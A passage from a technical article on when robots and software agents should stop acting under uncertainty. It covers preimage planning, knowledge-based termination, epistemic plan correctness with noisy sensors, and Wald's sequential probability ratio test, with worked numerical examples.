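If one motion isn't enough, the planner works backwards. *Automatic Planning of Fine Motions* (Mason, 1983) gives an example in which the robot starts somewhere in a region above the hole. Its direction can be off by up to 15 degrees, and friction makes it stick to any surface it hits within 15 degrees of the perpendicular.

1. The planner considers every direction for the last motion and finds the starting positions from which that motion works. Straight down works only from a small cone above the hole, because a robot that lands beside the hole may stick there. Down and to the left, at between 30 and 60 degrees from the vertical, works from a large wedge that includes the surface to the right of the hole, because at these angles the robot cannot stick to the surface or to the wall of the hole.
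2. It checks whether the robot's whole starting region lies inside one of these sets. In the example, it doesn't.
3. It treats the sets as new goals and looks for a motion that leads into one of them. One such motion leads into the large wedge from anywhere in the plane.
4. The starting region is now covered, so the planner stops. The robot executes the motions in the opposite order: it first moves into the wedge, then slides left until it drops into the hole.

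This strategy deliberately brings the peg down to one side of the hole, which makes a direct hit less likely but makes it clear which way the robot should slide the peg. Latombe and colleagues similarly note that a direct route may pass too few landmarks, the features that a robot can identify reliably, and that the robot may do better on a longer route that passes more.

Mason's termination predicate uses everything the robot has observed. It begins with all the trajectories possible given the starting region and the command, and deletes each one that a reading contradicts. The motion stops when every remaining trajectory is inside the same goal.

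Mason proved that the resulting plans are correct and that the method is "bounded-complete", meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists that uses no more than a fixed number of motions. The proof relies on the termination predicate being the best possible. If the predicate might never stop the robot, then some sequence of readings is always consistent with a position outside the goal. Any other predicate that stopped the robot on those readings might stop it outside the goal.

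The guarantee doesn't cover tasks where the number of motions needed has no upper limit. For example, a robot that has no position sensor and doesn't know whether the hole is to its left or right can sweep back and forth over ever larger distances until it finds the hole, but no fixed number of sweeps is sure to be enough. Mason also stressed that he had not implemented the method and that some of the sets it requires might not be computable.

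A planner also needs to consider several possible goals at once. In another of Mason's examples, a robot without a position sensor has to reach the flat top of a hill. It moves down until it touches something, and uses the direction of the contact force to determine whether it is on the top, the left slope or the right slope. From either slope, it moves up to the top. A planner that considers one intermediate goal at a time cannot find this plan, because it cannot guarantee that the robot will land on a particular slope.

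### Separating reachability from recognizability

*On Motion Planning with Uncertainty* (Erdmann, 1984) lists three questions that a planner has to answer: where to start, how to move, and "How do I know when I've gotten to where I'm going?" Preimages are hard to compute because doing so requires answering the first and third questions together. Erdmann showed that preimages in their general form are uncomputable, although he thought the cases responsible rarely arise in practice.

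In *Using Backprojections for Fine Motion Planning with Uncertainty*, Erdmann (1986) simplified the problem by treating reachability and recognizability separately. *Backprojections*, a section of an online planning textbook, defines reachability in terms of the points the robot is certain to reach, and recognizability as knowing from the history of actions and observations that it has reached them. A backprojection, which deals only with reachability, is the set of starting positions from which a motion is certain to enter the goal, whether or not the robot can tell. If the goal is a horizontal line in open space and the robot moves down with some error in direction, the backprojection is a triangle above the line. A robot that starts in the triangle will cross the line, but it may not notice and may keep moving.

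To make the robot stop, Erdmann's planner finds the parts of the goal that the robot can recognize, then computes backprojections from them. Latombe and colleagues implemented two ways of doing this.

One method uses the goal kernel, the set of goal positions whose sensor readings could never come from a position outside the goal. In open space, with only a position sensor whose error is at most ρ, the kernel leaves out a border of width 2ρ just inside the goal's edge. A robot in this border can get the same reading as a robot outside the goal, because the first robot's reading can be off by ρ towards the outside and the second's by ρ towards the inside.

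The other uses edges where friction is certain to hold the robot in place, so the robot only has to detect that it has stopped. The termination predicate compares two position readings, taken far enough apart in time that a moving robot would have covered at least 5ρ. The errors in the two readings add up to at most 2ρ. The readings are therefore at least 3ρ apart if the robot is moving and at most 2ρ apart if it is stuck, so a threshold of 2.5ρ separates the two cases.

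These shortcuts make planning practical in simple two-dimensional settings, but they usually give smaller preimages than the full definition. A planner that uses them may need more motions or miss a plan that exists.

### A robot on a line of numbered positions

A robot moving along a line can illustrate the difference between reaching a goal and recognizing that it has been reached. *The Complexity of Approximations for Epistemic Synthesis* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2016) describes a robot that starts at position 0 on a line numbered 0 to 10. At each step, it either moves one position to the right or stays where it is, and its position readings are off by at most 1.

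Suppose the goal is any position from 2 to 10. A reading of 3 means the robot is at 2, 3 or 4, so it must have reached the goal. A reading of 2 is not enough, because the robot could be at 1. At positions 2 and 3, the robot is in the goal but may still get a reading of 2 or lower. From position 4 onward, every reading is at least 3, so the goal kernel runs from 4 to 10.

If the goal is the single position 5, no single reading proves success, because the robot could get a reading of 5 at position 4 or 6 too. Two readings can be enough if the robot stays still between them. If the first reading is 4, the robot is at 3, 4 or 5, and if the second is 6, it is at 5, 6 or 7, so it must be at 5. If the robot tries to move one step between these two readings, the possible positions after the first reading grow to 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the second reading narrows them only to 5 or 6.

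However, a robot at 5 may never get both readings. If its sensor has a constant error, or happens to read 5 every time, the robot can wait forever without proof that it is at 5. LaValle (2020), in *Basic Nondeterministic Examples*, gives a version in which readings are off by up to 5. No plan can guarantee that the robot stops at 0, but a plan can guarantee that it stops between −5 and 5 without ever determining its exact position. Similarly, a robot whose readings are off by at most 1 is guaranteed to stop between 4 and 6 if it halts at the first reading of 5 or more. In both examples, a sensor error of up to e requires a goal 2e + 1 positions wide.

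### Halting when the robot knows

In *Knowledge as a Tool in Motion Planning and Uncertainty*, Brafman, Latombe and colleagues (1994) described such stopping rules in a logic of knowledge and time. In this logic, an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every situation compatible with the agent's observations and model of the world. The robot's program is then very short: halt if it knows that it is in the goal, and otherwise keep going.

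Whatever an agent knows in this sense is true, so a robot that follows the program can halt only in the goal, whatever sensor it has. The readings at which it halts depend on the sensor. For the goal of 2 to 10, Huang and van der Meyden's robot halts at a reading of 2 if its sensor is perfect, and at a reading of 3 or more if its readings can be off by 1.

Brafman and colleagues asked when a motion has a termination condition that is both sound and complete. A sound condition never stops the robot outside the goal, and a complete one always stops it eventually. A condition that never stops the robot is sound, just as a program that runs forever is partially correct. A sound condition can also stop the robot later than necessary.

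| The robot halts at a reading of at least | Where it can halt | Result for the goal 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | Unsafe, because it may halt at 1 |
| 3 | 2, 3 or 4 | Safe, and halts as soon as a reading proves success |
| 4 | 3, 4 or 5 | Safe, but ignores readings of 3 that prove success |

The delay can limit how far another robot can safely move. Huang and van der Meyden add a second robot that moves left along the line from position 10 and must not collide with the first. If the first robot halts at 4 or earlier, the second can safely advance until it halts somewhere from 5 to 7. If the first robot waits for a reading of 4, it may end up at 5, so the second has to stop one position sooner.

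Stopping at the first opportunity is not always best when the goal is only an intermediate one. In Mason's example, a peg has entered the region from which the second motion is certain to work. His predicate would stop the peg there and begin the second motion, even though the first motion might have taken it straight into the hole. He suggests that the predicate could delay the stop if the robot is sure to have another chance to stop.

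Programmers can also use knowledge as a loop condition. In *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024), a robot moves towards a wall until it knows that it is close enough. When its sonar reads 2, the robot could still be 3 units away, so it takes another step and measures again. If the sonar then reads 1, the robot knows that it is close enough. Unlike the loop "repeat until the reading is pass", this loop ends only when the robot is certain that the goal condition holds.

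### When the stopping rule is itself evidence

A robot's possible positions also depend on where it started and on when it would already have stopped. Lozano-Pérez and colleagues had shown that a termination predicate can recognize more of the goal if it takes the starting region into account. Latombe and colleagues found that it can recognize still more if it also takes its own stopping rule into account. They believed others had missed this.

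This matters on the numbered line when the goal has an upper end. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) describes a robot whose environment pushes it to the right, at most one position per step, until it halts. The goal is 2, 3 or 4, and readings are again off by at most 1. The solution is to halt at the first reading of 3 or more.

By itself, a reading of 5 is compatible with positions 4, 5 and 6, two of which are outside the goal. But a robot that follows this rule can never reach position 5, because every possible reading at position 4 is at least 3 and would make it halt there. A reading of 5 therefore proves that the robot is at position 4.

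This proof is circular, since a reading of 5 proves success only because the robot halts at readings of 3, 4 and 5. If the designer instead made it halt only at a reading of exactly 3, the robot might read 4 at position 3 and 5 at position 4, and go on to position 5. Readings of 4 and 5 would then not prove success, so a robot that considers only its current reading would be right not to halt at them. Both rules therefore match the instruction "halt exactly when you know that you are in the goal", but only "3 or more" ensures that the robot stops. Brafman and colleagues found that, for this reason, an optimal safe rule can have more than one implementation.

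For the planner, the preimage depends on the termination predicate, which depends on both the preimage and itself. Latombe and colleagues called this a very difficult recursive problem and solved it only for particular examples. Huang and van der Meyden note that even deciding whether a knowledge-based program has an implementation is intractable. They study approximate implementations, which require only sufficient conditions for knowledge. An approximate implementation always exists, but it may be useless, such as one in which the robot never halts.

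The circularity disappears if the robot counts its steps. What it knows at step 10 then depends on the stopping rule at steps 0 to 9 but not on the rule at step 10 or later, so a designer can work out the rule one step at a time. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Robot* does this by computer for the goal of 2 to 4. If the robot also remembers all its readings, it halts for good once it knows that it is in the goal. If it has only the step count and its current reading, it may halt at a reading of 3, read 2 on the next step and release its brakes, even though it hasn't moved.

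### When the error limit is wrong

All these proofs depend on the error limit. If the error is at most 1, the check "the reading is at least 3" never passes falsely for the goal of 2 to 10. But if one reading in a thousand is too high by 2, a robot at position 1 can read 3 and halt outside the goal, so passing the check no longer means that the robot knows it has reached the goal. If its wheels slip and it takes 100 readings at position 1, the chance of at least one such error is about 10 percent.

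A designer can choose a wider error limit for safety, but the robot may then be unable to tell when it has reached the goal. In the example with a goal of 2 to 4, if readings can be off by 2, the robot might read 3 at every position from 1 to 5. A robot that never left position 1 could get the same readings, so no rule can guarantee a stop in the goal. If errors have no upper limit, as with a bell curve, every reading is compatible with every position. The robot then never knows where it is, so the knowledge-based program never halts.

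Readings sometimes reveal that the limit is wrong. If a robot at rest reads 3 and then 6, no position fits both readings, and Mason's list of possible trajectories would be empty. But a single bad reading, such as 3 at position 1, may contradict nothing. Latombe and colleagues valued explicit limits partly because engineers can check which assumption was wrong when a plan fails. They also describe work by Bruce Donald, who allowed for errors in the robot's model of its surroundings. His strategies may fail, but only in ways the robot can recognize.

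### Planning backwards over beliefs

To plan with errors that have no strict limit, researchers replaced the set of possible positions with a probability distribution over positions, called a belief. *Preimages* (LaValle, 2020) defines a preimage as a set of histories, each containing the robot's initial information, actions and observations. A belief summarizes such a history, so a preimage can also be a set of beliefs, and the idea still applies when planning with probabilities.

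*Pre-image Backchaining in Belief Space for Mobile Manipulation* (Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2016) presents a planner for robots that move around and handle objects over many steps. Its goals are conditions on the robot's belief, similar to those in *On Plans With Loops and Noise* (2018), where a plan may have to raise a degree of belief above 0.8.

The port robot can serve as a simplified example. Its goal is now a belief of at least 0.95 that the container is on pile 2. Taking the container works 80 percent of the time, and so does putting it on the pile, provided that the robot is holding it. The drive between the docks always works. A camera then checks the pile, with t = 0.95 and f = 0.05. The planner starts from the goal:

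| Step, starting with the last | Belief needed before the step |
|---|---|
| The camera reports the container on pile 2 | 0.5 that the container is there |
| The robot puts the container on pile 2 | 0.625 that the robot is holding it |
| The robot takes the container from pile 1 | No belief about the grip needed, because the step itself leads to a belief of 0.8 |

The first row follows from Bayes' rule. A success signal multiplies the odds of G by t/f, which is 19 here. A belief of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, so even odds before the signal are enough. In the second row, 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. After taking the container, the robot has a belief of 0.8, which is more than 0.625, so it doesn't need to check its grip before driving off.

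When the robot carries out the plan, its belief that the container is on the pile is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 before the camera check. A success signal raises the belief to about 0.97, but the signal appears in only about 63 percent of runs. In the others, the belief falls to about 0.09, and the robot needs a new plan.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez deal with such surprises similarly. Their planner uses a simplified model in which each step changes the belief predictably. The robot monitors its actual belief during execution and replans if that belief differs from the prediction. Planning is easier because the planner doesn't have to account for every possible reading, but the plan no longer guarantees that the robot will reach its goal on the first try.

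The condition for halting has also become weaker. A robot that stops when its belief that it has reached the goal is 0.97 will be wrong about 3 times in 100 if its probabilities are accurate. Whether that is good enough depends on how bad it is to stop too early and how bad it is to carry on.

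## Plans that are correct only if the agent knows the goal holds

A termination predicate tells a robot when to end a single motion, but a plan that senses, branches and loops needs a definition of correctness for the whole plan. Levesque (1996), in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, observed that planners could already generate plans that branch on sensor results, but that nobody had clearly stated what those planners were supposed to produce. He defined a plan as a program that the robot knows, before it starts, will lead to a final situation in which the goal holds, whatever its sensors report along the way. The robot need not know in advance which actions it will perform or how many.

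### A tree of unknown thickness

The usual illustration is a robot that has to fell a tree. Vaishak Belle uses it in *On Plans With Loops and Noise* to restate Levesque's definition and then to extend it to noisy actions and sensors. Each chop reduces the tree's thickness d by one unit. The robot knows only that d is a whole number from 1 to 10. Its sensor reports "up" while the tree stands and "down" once d is 0, which is the goal condition G. No fixed number of chops suits every tree, but a short loop does:

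1. Chop.
2. Look.
3. If the sensor reports "up", go back to step 1. If it reports "down", halt.

Belle writes the definition in the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation consists of a starting state and the actions performed since. S₀ is the actual starting situation, and K(s, S₀) holds if the robot in S₀ cannot rule out that it is in s. Here K links S₀ to ten situations, one for each thickness. As before, the robot knows whatever is true in all the situations it cannot rule out. After each action, it works out the action's effect in each of these situations and discards those in which the sensor would have given a different result.

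Suppose the tree is three units thick. After the first chop the sensor reports "up", so the robot discards the situation in which the tree was one unit thick. The second "up" rules out a thickness of two. After the third chop the sensor reports "down", which rules out thicknesses from four to ten. In the only situation left, d = 0, so the robot knows the tree is down.

In symbols, a plan is correct for G if

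∀s [K(s, S₀) → ∃s′ (T\*(q₀, s, q_F, s′) ∧ G(s′))]

Here q₀ and q_F are the first and final steps of the plan, and T\* means that running the plan takes it from q₀ to q_F while the world goes from s to s′. The plan therefore reaches its final step with G true from every situation the robot initially considers possible. After halting, the robot knows that G holds, because every situation that still fits its observations is the end of one of these successful runs.

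The formula requires only that each starting situation have some successful run. Belle's *Analyzing Generalized Planning Under Nondeterminism* proves that this amounts to total correctness when sensing is exact and actions are predictable. The starting situation then determines every reading and every later step, so each start has exactly one run. If that run halts with G true, no other run from the same start can loop forever or halt in the wrong state. In the tree example, the robot halts only when it reads "down", and it reads "down" only when the tree is down, so it halts exactly when it succeeds.

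### Progress that does not show in the robot's beliefs

Levesque's definition examines each possible starting situation separately. Many planners take the simpler approach of planning over belief states. In this literature, a belief state is the set of states the agent considers possible, without probabilities. Looking is then an action with two possible outcomes, and the plan must end in a belief state where the agent knows the goal holds, whichever outcomes occur.

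Sardina, De Giacomo and colleagues (2006), in *On the Limits of Planning over Belief States under Strict Uncertainty*, proved that any plan that passes this test has a fixed upper limit on its number of actions. Their proof uses a tree that branches at each step into all the possible outcomes. Each step has finitely many outcomes, so if the tree had no maximum depth, it would contain an infinite branch. The plan would never reach the goal along that branch, so it would fail the test.

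The tree-felling loop passes if the robot knows an upper limit on the thickness, but fails if the tree could be of any thickness. In the second case the robot has only three possible belief states: it knows the tree is up, knows it is down, or does not know which. After a chop it does not know. If it then looks and reads "up", it is back in the first state, with every thickness from one unit upwards still possible. The diagram therefore allows the sensor to report "up" forever. But an actual tree that needs n chops falls after n chops, so no tree corresponds to this infinite branch.

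Sardina and colleagues repaired the test by returning to Levesque's approach. They take each starting world in turn, let it determine all the readings, and require the resulting run to end with the goal known. Every run of the loop is now finite, although there is no maximum length. To show that the repaired test is not too lenient, they added a world in which the "tree" is a steel lamp post that no amount of chopping will fell. The test then correctly rejects every plan. Yet the planning problem over belief states still has the same three states and the same transitions, so a planner that uses only those transitions cannot distinguish a task that the robot can complete from one that it might never complete.

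These results apply to agents without probabilities. Sardina and colleagues suspected that probabilities would let a purely belief-based test recognize progress, as the following example illustrates. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 1 percent to the tree being a lamp post. If the tree is wooden, it needs one chop with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, and so on. After ten chops and ten readings of "up", the probability of the lamp post is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1024), or about 91 percent. The robot now has good reason to give up, even though the set of possibilities looks the same as it did before the first chop.

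### Actions that may fail

In the second stage of Belle's extension, sensing is still exact but a chop can fail. In *On Plans With Loops and Noise*, a chop removes one unit with probability 0.9 and does nothing with probability 0.1. The relation U\* replaces T\*. It follows the plan through every outcome that the robot cannot distinguish from the intended one, and the definition otherwise stays the same:

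∀s [K(s, S₀) → ∃s′ (U\*(q₀, s, q_F, s′) ∧ G(s′))]

However, the formula's meaning has changed, because one starting situation can now lead to many runs. The formula still requires only one of them to succeed, so it describes a weak plan. Belle's later paper gives the example of a plan that flips a coin until it comes up tails, in a world where if the first flip is heads, every later flip is too. The plan meets the definition because one possible run reaches the goal, even though the other never ends.

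Belle therefore separates two conditions that Levesque's definition combined, partial correctness and termination. Belle's termination condition requires that the plan can still get to its final step from every point a run can reach. One successful run from each start guarantees both conditions when there is no noise, but neither when there is. The tree-felling loop satisfies both even when chops can fail, because some continuation always fells the tree and the exact sensor prevents the robot from halting before then. But no number of chops is certain to be enough. Belle recommends requiring an upper limit to keep computation finite, which would exclude this loop and every other plan that retries until it succeeds.

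Termination in Belle's sense differs slightly from termination with probability one. He states that the two are equivalent if actions have discrete outcomes. That is true if the plan and its environment have finitely many states, but not in general. A loop that exits in round n with probability 1/(n + 1)² can exit in any round, so it satisfies Belle's condition, yet half of its runs never end. With continuous outcomes, a plan can also succeed with probability one without succeeding on every run. In one of his examples, a robot at position 0 makes a single noisy move, and its goal is to be anywhere except 0. It succeeds with probability one, although one possible run leaves it at 0.

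A designer can also accept a plan that fails in some starting worlds. Suppose the robot gives a weight of 0.4 to a wooden tree one unit thick, 0.4 to a wooden tree two units thick, and 0.2 to a metal tree. The loop fails the definition because of the metal tree. It would pass a version that covers only worlds with a weight above 0.3, as well as one that requires success in worlds with a total weight of at least 0.7. Belle does not think any one of these definitions is right for every purpose.

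### Searching for loops that are likely enough to succeed

Hu and De Giacomo's method searches for a correct plan by building it one transition at a time, simulating its runs, and backtracking whenever a run fails. It treats a run as failed when the run returns to the same step of the plan in the same state of the world. This is right in a deterministic world, where the run would repeat forever. But a port robot whose grip has slipped is also back at the same step in the same state, and its next attempt may well work.

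Treszkai and Belle (2019), in *A Correctness Result for Synthesizing Plans With Loops in Stochastic Domains*, proved that the older method reports failure whenever every candidate plan has at least one run that loops in this way. It also reports failure whenever every candidate has at least one run from which the goal cannot be reached. With unreliable actions, even the best available plan often has a run of one of these kinds.

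Two numbers can replace the requirement that every run succeed. The likelihood of a run is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes. The likelihood of termination is the sum of the likelihoods of all runs that halt, and the likelihood of goal termination is the sum for those that halt with the goal G true. A designer can then ask, for example, for a plan that halts in more than 80 percent of cases and reaches the goal in more than 60 percent.

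Loops produce infinitely many runs, but their likelihoods form a series with a simple sum. Suppose the port robot's grip holds with probability 0.7 and slips harmlessly with probability 0.2, and that with probability 0.1 the container falls into the harbor and the robot halts. The robot can succeed at once, after one slip, after two slips, and so on, so its likelihood of success is

0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2² × 0.7 + … = 0.7 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.875.

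The container ends up in the harbor in the other 12.5 percent of cases. The likelihood of termination is 1.

Treszkai and Belle's search algorithm, PANDOR, keeps a lower and an upper bound on each partial plan's likelihood of goal termination. It raises the lower bound when a run succeeds and reduces the upper bound when a run fails. It accepts the plan once the lower bound reaches the required value and abandons it if the upper bound drops below that value. It also recognizes groups of loops that each appear to have an exit but lead only into one another. Every plan it returns meets the requirement, and it finds a suitable plan if one of the permitted size exists. However, the search is exhaustive, and the time to simulate a single plan can grow exponentially with the length of its runs.

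In this framework, the state of the world determines the observation. A designer can still model noisy checks by including the latest reading in the state and letting each check change it at random. For the coding agent that retries until its tests pass, the likelihood of goal termination is then pt/q, as in the exit formula.

### When the sensor is noisy too

Levesque ended his 1996 paper by noting that his account did not yet cover noisy sensors, and the third stage of Belle's extension is meant to fill that gap. Without it, a noisy sensor can make the original loop fail. The sensor in Belle's later paper reports "down" 80 percent of the time when the tree is down (t = 0.8) and 10 percent of the time when it is standing (f = 0.1). If chops always work and the tree is three units thick, the loop halts after the first or second chop, with the tree still standing, in 19 percent of runs. In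 16 percent, it fells the tree but reads "up" and calls for a fourth chop, which is impossible because nothing is left to chop. In the remaining 65 percent, it fells the tree and halts at once.

An exact reading lets the robot discard situations, but a noisy one only changes their weights according to Bayes' rule. The robot's belief in a statement is the share of the total weight on situations where the statement is true.

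The third definition runs the plan on the robot's beliefs:

∀s [K(s, S₀) → ∃s′ (V\*(q₀, s̄, q_F, s̄′) ∧ G(s̄′))]

The bar over s stands for all the situations the robot considers possible when it is in s. The relation V\* means that the plan gets from its first step to its last while these possibilities and their weights change with each action and reading. G must hold in all the situations that remain possible at the end, so the robot has to halt knowing G. Belle calls such a plan epistemically correct. Since noisy readings may never produce knowledge, the goal in his main example is for the robot to believe, with a probability above 0.8, that the tree is at most five units thick.

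In that example, the robot starts with equal weights on the ten thicknesses, so its belief that d ≤ 5 is 0.5. Each chop removes one unit on average, with an error that follows a bell curve of variance 0.25. The sensor now gives a number, which also varies around the true thickness along a bell curve. The robot chops, reads 5.5, chops again, reads 4.5, reads 3.9 and halts. Belle reports only whether the belief is above or below 0.5 along the way and that it ends above 0.8. His formulas give the sensor's variance as 0.25 in one place and 1 in another. Bayes' rule gives the following beliefs for the two values:

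| Step | Belief that d ≤ 5, sensor variance 1 | Belief that d ≤ 5, sensor variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chop | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Read 5.5 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Chop | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Read 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Read 3.9 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The reading of 5.5 is evidence that the tree is still too thick, and it is stronger evidence if the sensor is precise. The second chop offsets this evidence. With the noisier sensor, the robot needs both of the last two readings to pass 0.8, but with the more precise one it could have halted after the first of those two.

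The plan checks only whether each reading is above or below 6 and does not calculate these beliefs. Belle describes it as correct with respect to the readings 5.5, 4.5 and 3.9. Three readings of 5.9 would lead to the same steps, but with a sensor variance of 1, the robot would then halt with a belief of only about 0.15. The plan is therefore shown to be "epistemically correct" only for one series of readings, and a designer who wants a guarantee for every series has to check the others too.

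### The plan with the saw

Belle proved two theorems relating epistemic correctness to the older definitions. If there is no noise and G is a statement about the world, every epistemically correct plan is also correct in Levesque's sense. The logic assumes that the actual situation is always among those the robot considers possible, so whatever is true in all of them is actually true.

With noise, an epistemically correct plan need not terminate, even in the weak sense that every run can still be completed. Belle's counterexample is a robot that has to fell a tree one unit thick and first has to pick up a saw. The pick-up can fail, and the robot gets no signal either way. The plan has four steps:

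1. Pick up the saw and go to step 2.
2. Chop. If the result is "down", go to step 4. If it is "up", go to step 3.
3. Carry on without ever halting.
4. Halt.

If the robot picks up the saw, the chop fells the tree and the sensor reports "down". This reading rules out a failed pick-up, so the robot halts knowing that the tree is down. Because of this run, the plan is epistemically correct. If the pick-up fails, the tree stays up, the sensor reports "up", and the robot enters step 3 and never leaves it.

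The definition misses the second run because V\* uses the readings that result when the robot's actions go as the plan advises. A failed pick-up enters the calculation only as something the robot considers possible, and the reading of "down" then eliminates it. U\*, by contrast, covers both runs and uses the readings from each.

If the pick-up works nine times in ten, the robot gets stuck in one run out of ten, but the plan is judged the same as one that always works. Sending the robot from step 3 back to step 1 would fix the plan, because the robot could try again to pick up the saw. Belle admits that his plan may be unwise, but he does not find the theorem surprising, because sensing eliminates the worlds that do not fit the observations. This explains well what the robot should believe after it reads "down", but it does not help a designer predict how often the robot will read "down".

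### When belief and world agree

An obvious objection to epistemic correctness is that it guarantees what the agent believes, not what is true. A robot can believe with probability 0.88 that a tree is at most five units thick when the tree is seven units thick. If the agent's model of its sensor is wrong, such errors can be common. Suppose the refund agent's goal is a belief above 0.9 that the refund is in the ledger. Under its assumed figures, one "ok" brings its belief to 0.917. If the payment system has started to answer "ok" to every request, the agent will reach its goal on every ticket, including the 30 percent that have no refund.

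If the model is right, the objection is much weaker. According to a theorem in *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments*, when a program that tracks its own beliefs ends with a given belief, that belief gives the actual probability of each state. If many runs end with a belief of 0.88 that d ≤ 5, the tree will be at most five units thick in 88 percent of them. So an agent that halts only when its belief is above 0.8 will be right in more than 80 percent of the runs in which it halts. Waiting for a favorable reading does not invalidate this result, because the agent's belief also takes account of all the unfavorable ones.

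The theorem holds because the same probabilities govern both the environment and the agent's calculations. For a real agent, somebody has to make sure that the probabilities it uses match those of its environment. The starting weights have to reflect how often each situation occurs, and every situation that can occur needs a weight above zero. If a robot starts with zero weight on the lamp post, that weight will stay at zero however many chops fail. The probabilities for the agent's actions also have to be right.

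The sensor model must be accurate under the conditions in which the agent uses the sensor. In the tree example, suppose the robot assumes a variance of 0.25 when the true variance is 1. After the reading of 4.5, its belief is 0.89 and it may halt, although the readings justify a belief of only 0.75.

The model must also correctly describe how errors in different readings are related. If the refund agent asks twice, receives "ok" both times and treats the replies as independent, its belief rises from 0.917 to 0.981. But if the payment system just repeated a stored answer, the second "ok" adds no information, and the belief should stay at 0.917.

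Levesque's original definition also depends on a sensor model, with t = 1 and f = 0, and Treszkai and Belle's likelihoods depend on the probabilities the designer assumes. Someone can find an error in any of these models only by comparing the agent's reports with evidence from outside the model, for example by reading the ledger or looking at the tree.

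## When to stop on evidence that never reaches certainty

Even if an agent's probabilities match its environment, the designer has to decide how probable the agent must consider success before it stops. Requiring a probability of 1 would keep the agent working forever, because no finite series of noisy readings can raise the probability that high.

Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds (the probability that G holds divided by the probability that it does not), shows why. A pass multiplies the odds by t/f, and a fail multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). If t and f are both strictly between 0 and 1, both factors are positive and finite. An agent whose belief starts strictly between 0 and 1 has positive, finite odds, and the odds stay positive and finite after any finite number of passes and fails, so the belief never reaches 0 or 1.

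Suppose an agent has a belief of 0.5 that G holds, or odds of 1 to 1, and runs a check with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Each pass multiplies the odds by 9 and each fail divides them by 9, provided that the errors are independent given whether G holds.

| Passes in a row | Odds of G | Belief | Chance that stopping is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.900 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 0.988 | 1 in 82 |
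| 3 | 729 to 1 | 0.9986 | 1 in 730 |

After ten passes the odds are about 3.5 billion to 1, which is close enough to certainty for almost any purpose. But ten checks may be a greater burden than the mistake they prevent, and the readings may not all agree.

### Wald's test

Factory inspectors faced the same problem when they had to accept or reject a batch from a sample. The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes schemes from 1929 in which the inspector draws a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, extended this idea to tests in which the inspector decides after every observation whether to continue.

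His sequential probability ratio test keeps one number, the likelihood ratio Λ. This is the probability of the readings so far if G holds, divided by their probability if G does not hold. The designer chooses an upper boundary A, above 1, and a lower boundary B, below 1. After each check:

1. If Λ is at least A, the agent concludes that G holds.
2. If Λ is at most B, it concludes that G does not hold.
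3. If Λ is between the boundaries, it checks again.

Let x be the acceptable probability of concluding that G holds when it does not, and y the acceptable probability of the opposite mistake. Wald's boundaries are A = (1 − y)/x and B = y/(1 − x).

The error guarantee holds because every series of readings that ends at the upper boundary is at least A times as likely if G holds as if it does not. Summing over all these series shows that the agent is at least A times as likely to conclude "G holds" when that is true as when it is false. The probability of reaching this conclusion when it is true is at most 1, so the probability of reaching it when it is false is at most 1/A, however long the agent keeps checking. By the same argument, the probability of concluding that G does not hold when it does is at most B.

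Suppose the designer accepts about a 2 percent chance of each mistake, so that A = 49 and B = 1/49. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, Λ is 9 raised to the number of passes minus the number of fails. A lead of one pass gives 9, which is below 49, and a lead of two gives 81. The agent therefore stops as soon as either passes or fails lead by two.

Taking the readings in pairs makes the length of this test easy to calculate. Two readings agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and agreement ends the test. If they disagree, they cancel out and the agent is back where it started. The agent needs 1/0.82 = 1.22 pairs on average, or 2.44 checks. When a pair agrees, both readings are wrong in 0.01/0.82 = 1.2 percent of cases.

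| Lead required | Wrong conclusions | Average number of checks | Fixed number of checks that does as well by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 3.7 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.015% | 5.0 | 13 |

Most of the saving comes from the easy cases. A fixed plan of five checks continues after three passes in a row, although the last two readings cannot change the majority. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with error probabilities as low needs fewer observations on average, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Some runs can be long because the number of checks has no upper limit, but a test that requires a lead of two goes beyond ten checks only about once in 5,300 runs.

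The guarantee requires counting fails as well as passes, so it does not cover an agent that follows the exit formula's rule of stopping at the first pass.

It also covers only the test's error rates, but the belief in G still depends on how often G holds. If only 5 percent of refund requests end up in the ledger, a lead of two passes raises the belief to just 0.81. An agent that knows its starting belief should adjust the boundaries to account for it.

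### Weighing a wrong stop against another check

A designer can derive the acceptable error rates from the losses involved instead of choosing them by feel. Let L be the loss if the agent stops when G is false, c the loss from making one more check, and b the agent's current probability that G is true. Stopping now has an expected loss of (1 − b)L. Another check adds c and can save at most (1 − b)L, so the agent should stop once (1 − b)L is no larger than c.

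To find out whether it should stop even earlier, the designer has to include what the agent does after bad news. Suppose that closing a ticket without a refund costs the shop $50, a check costs $1, and the agent can hand the ticket to a human colleague for $10. The rates are still t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. After one pass, the belief is 0.9, and the agent has three options:

- Closing the ticket costs 0.1 × $50 = $5 on average.
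- Handing it over costs $10.
- Checking once more and then choosing the cheaper of the other two costs $3.30. With probability 0.82 the check passes, the belief rises to 0.988 and closing costs $0.61. With probability 0.18 it fails, the belief falls back to 0.5 and the agent hands the ticket over for $10. The sum is $1 + 0.82 × $0.61 + 0.18 × $10.

The second check is therefore worth paying for, but a third is not, because it costs $1 and the expected loss after two passes is only $0.61.

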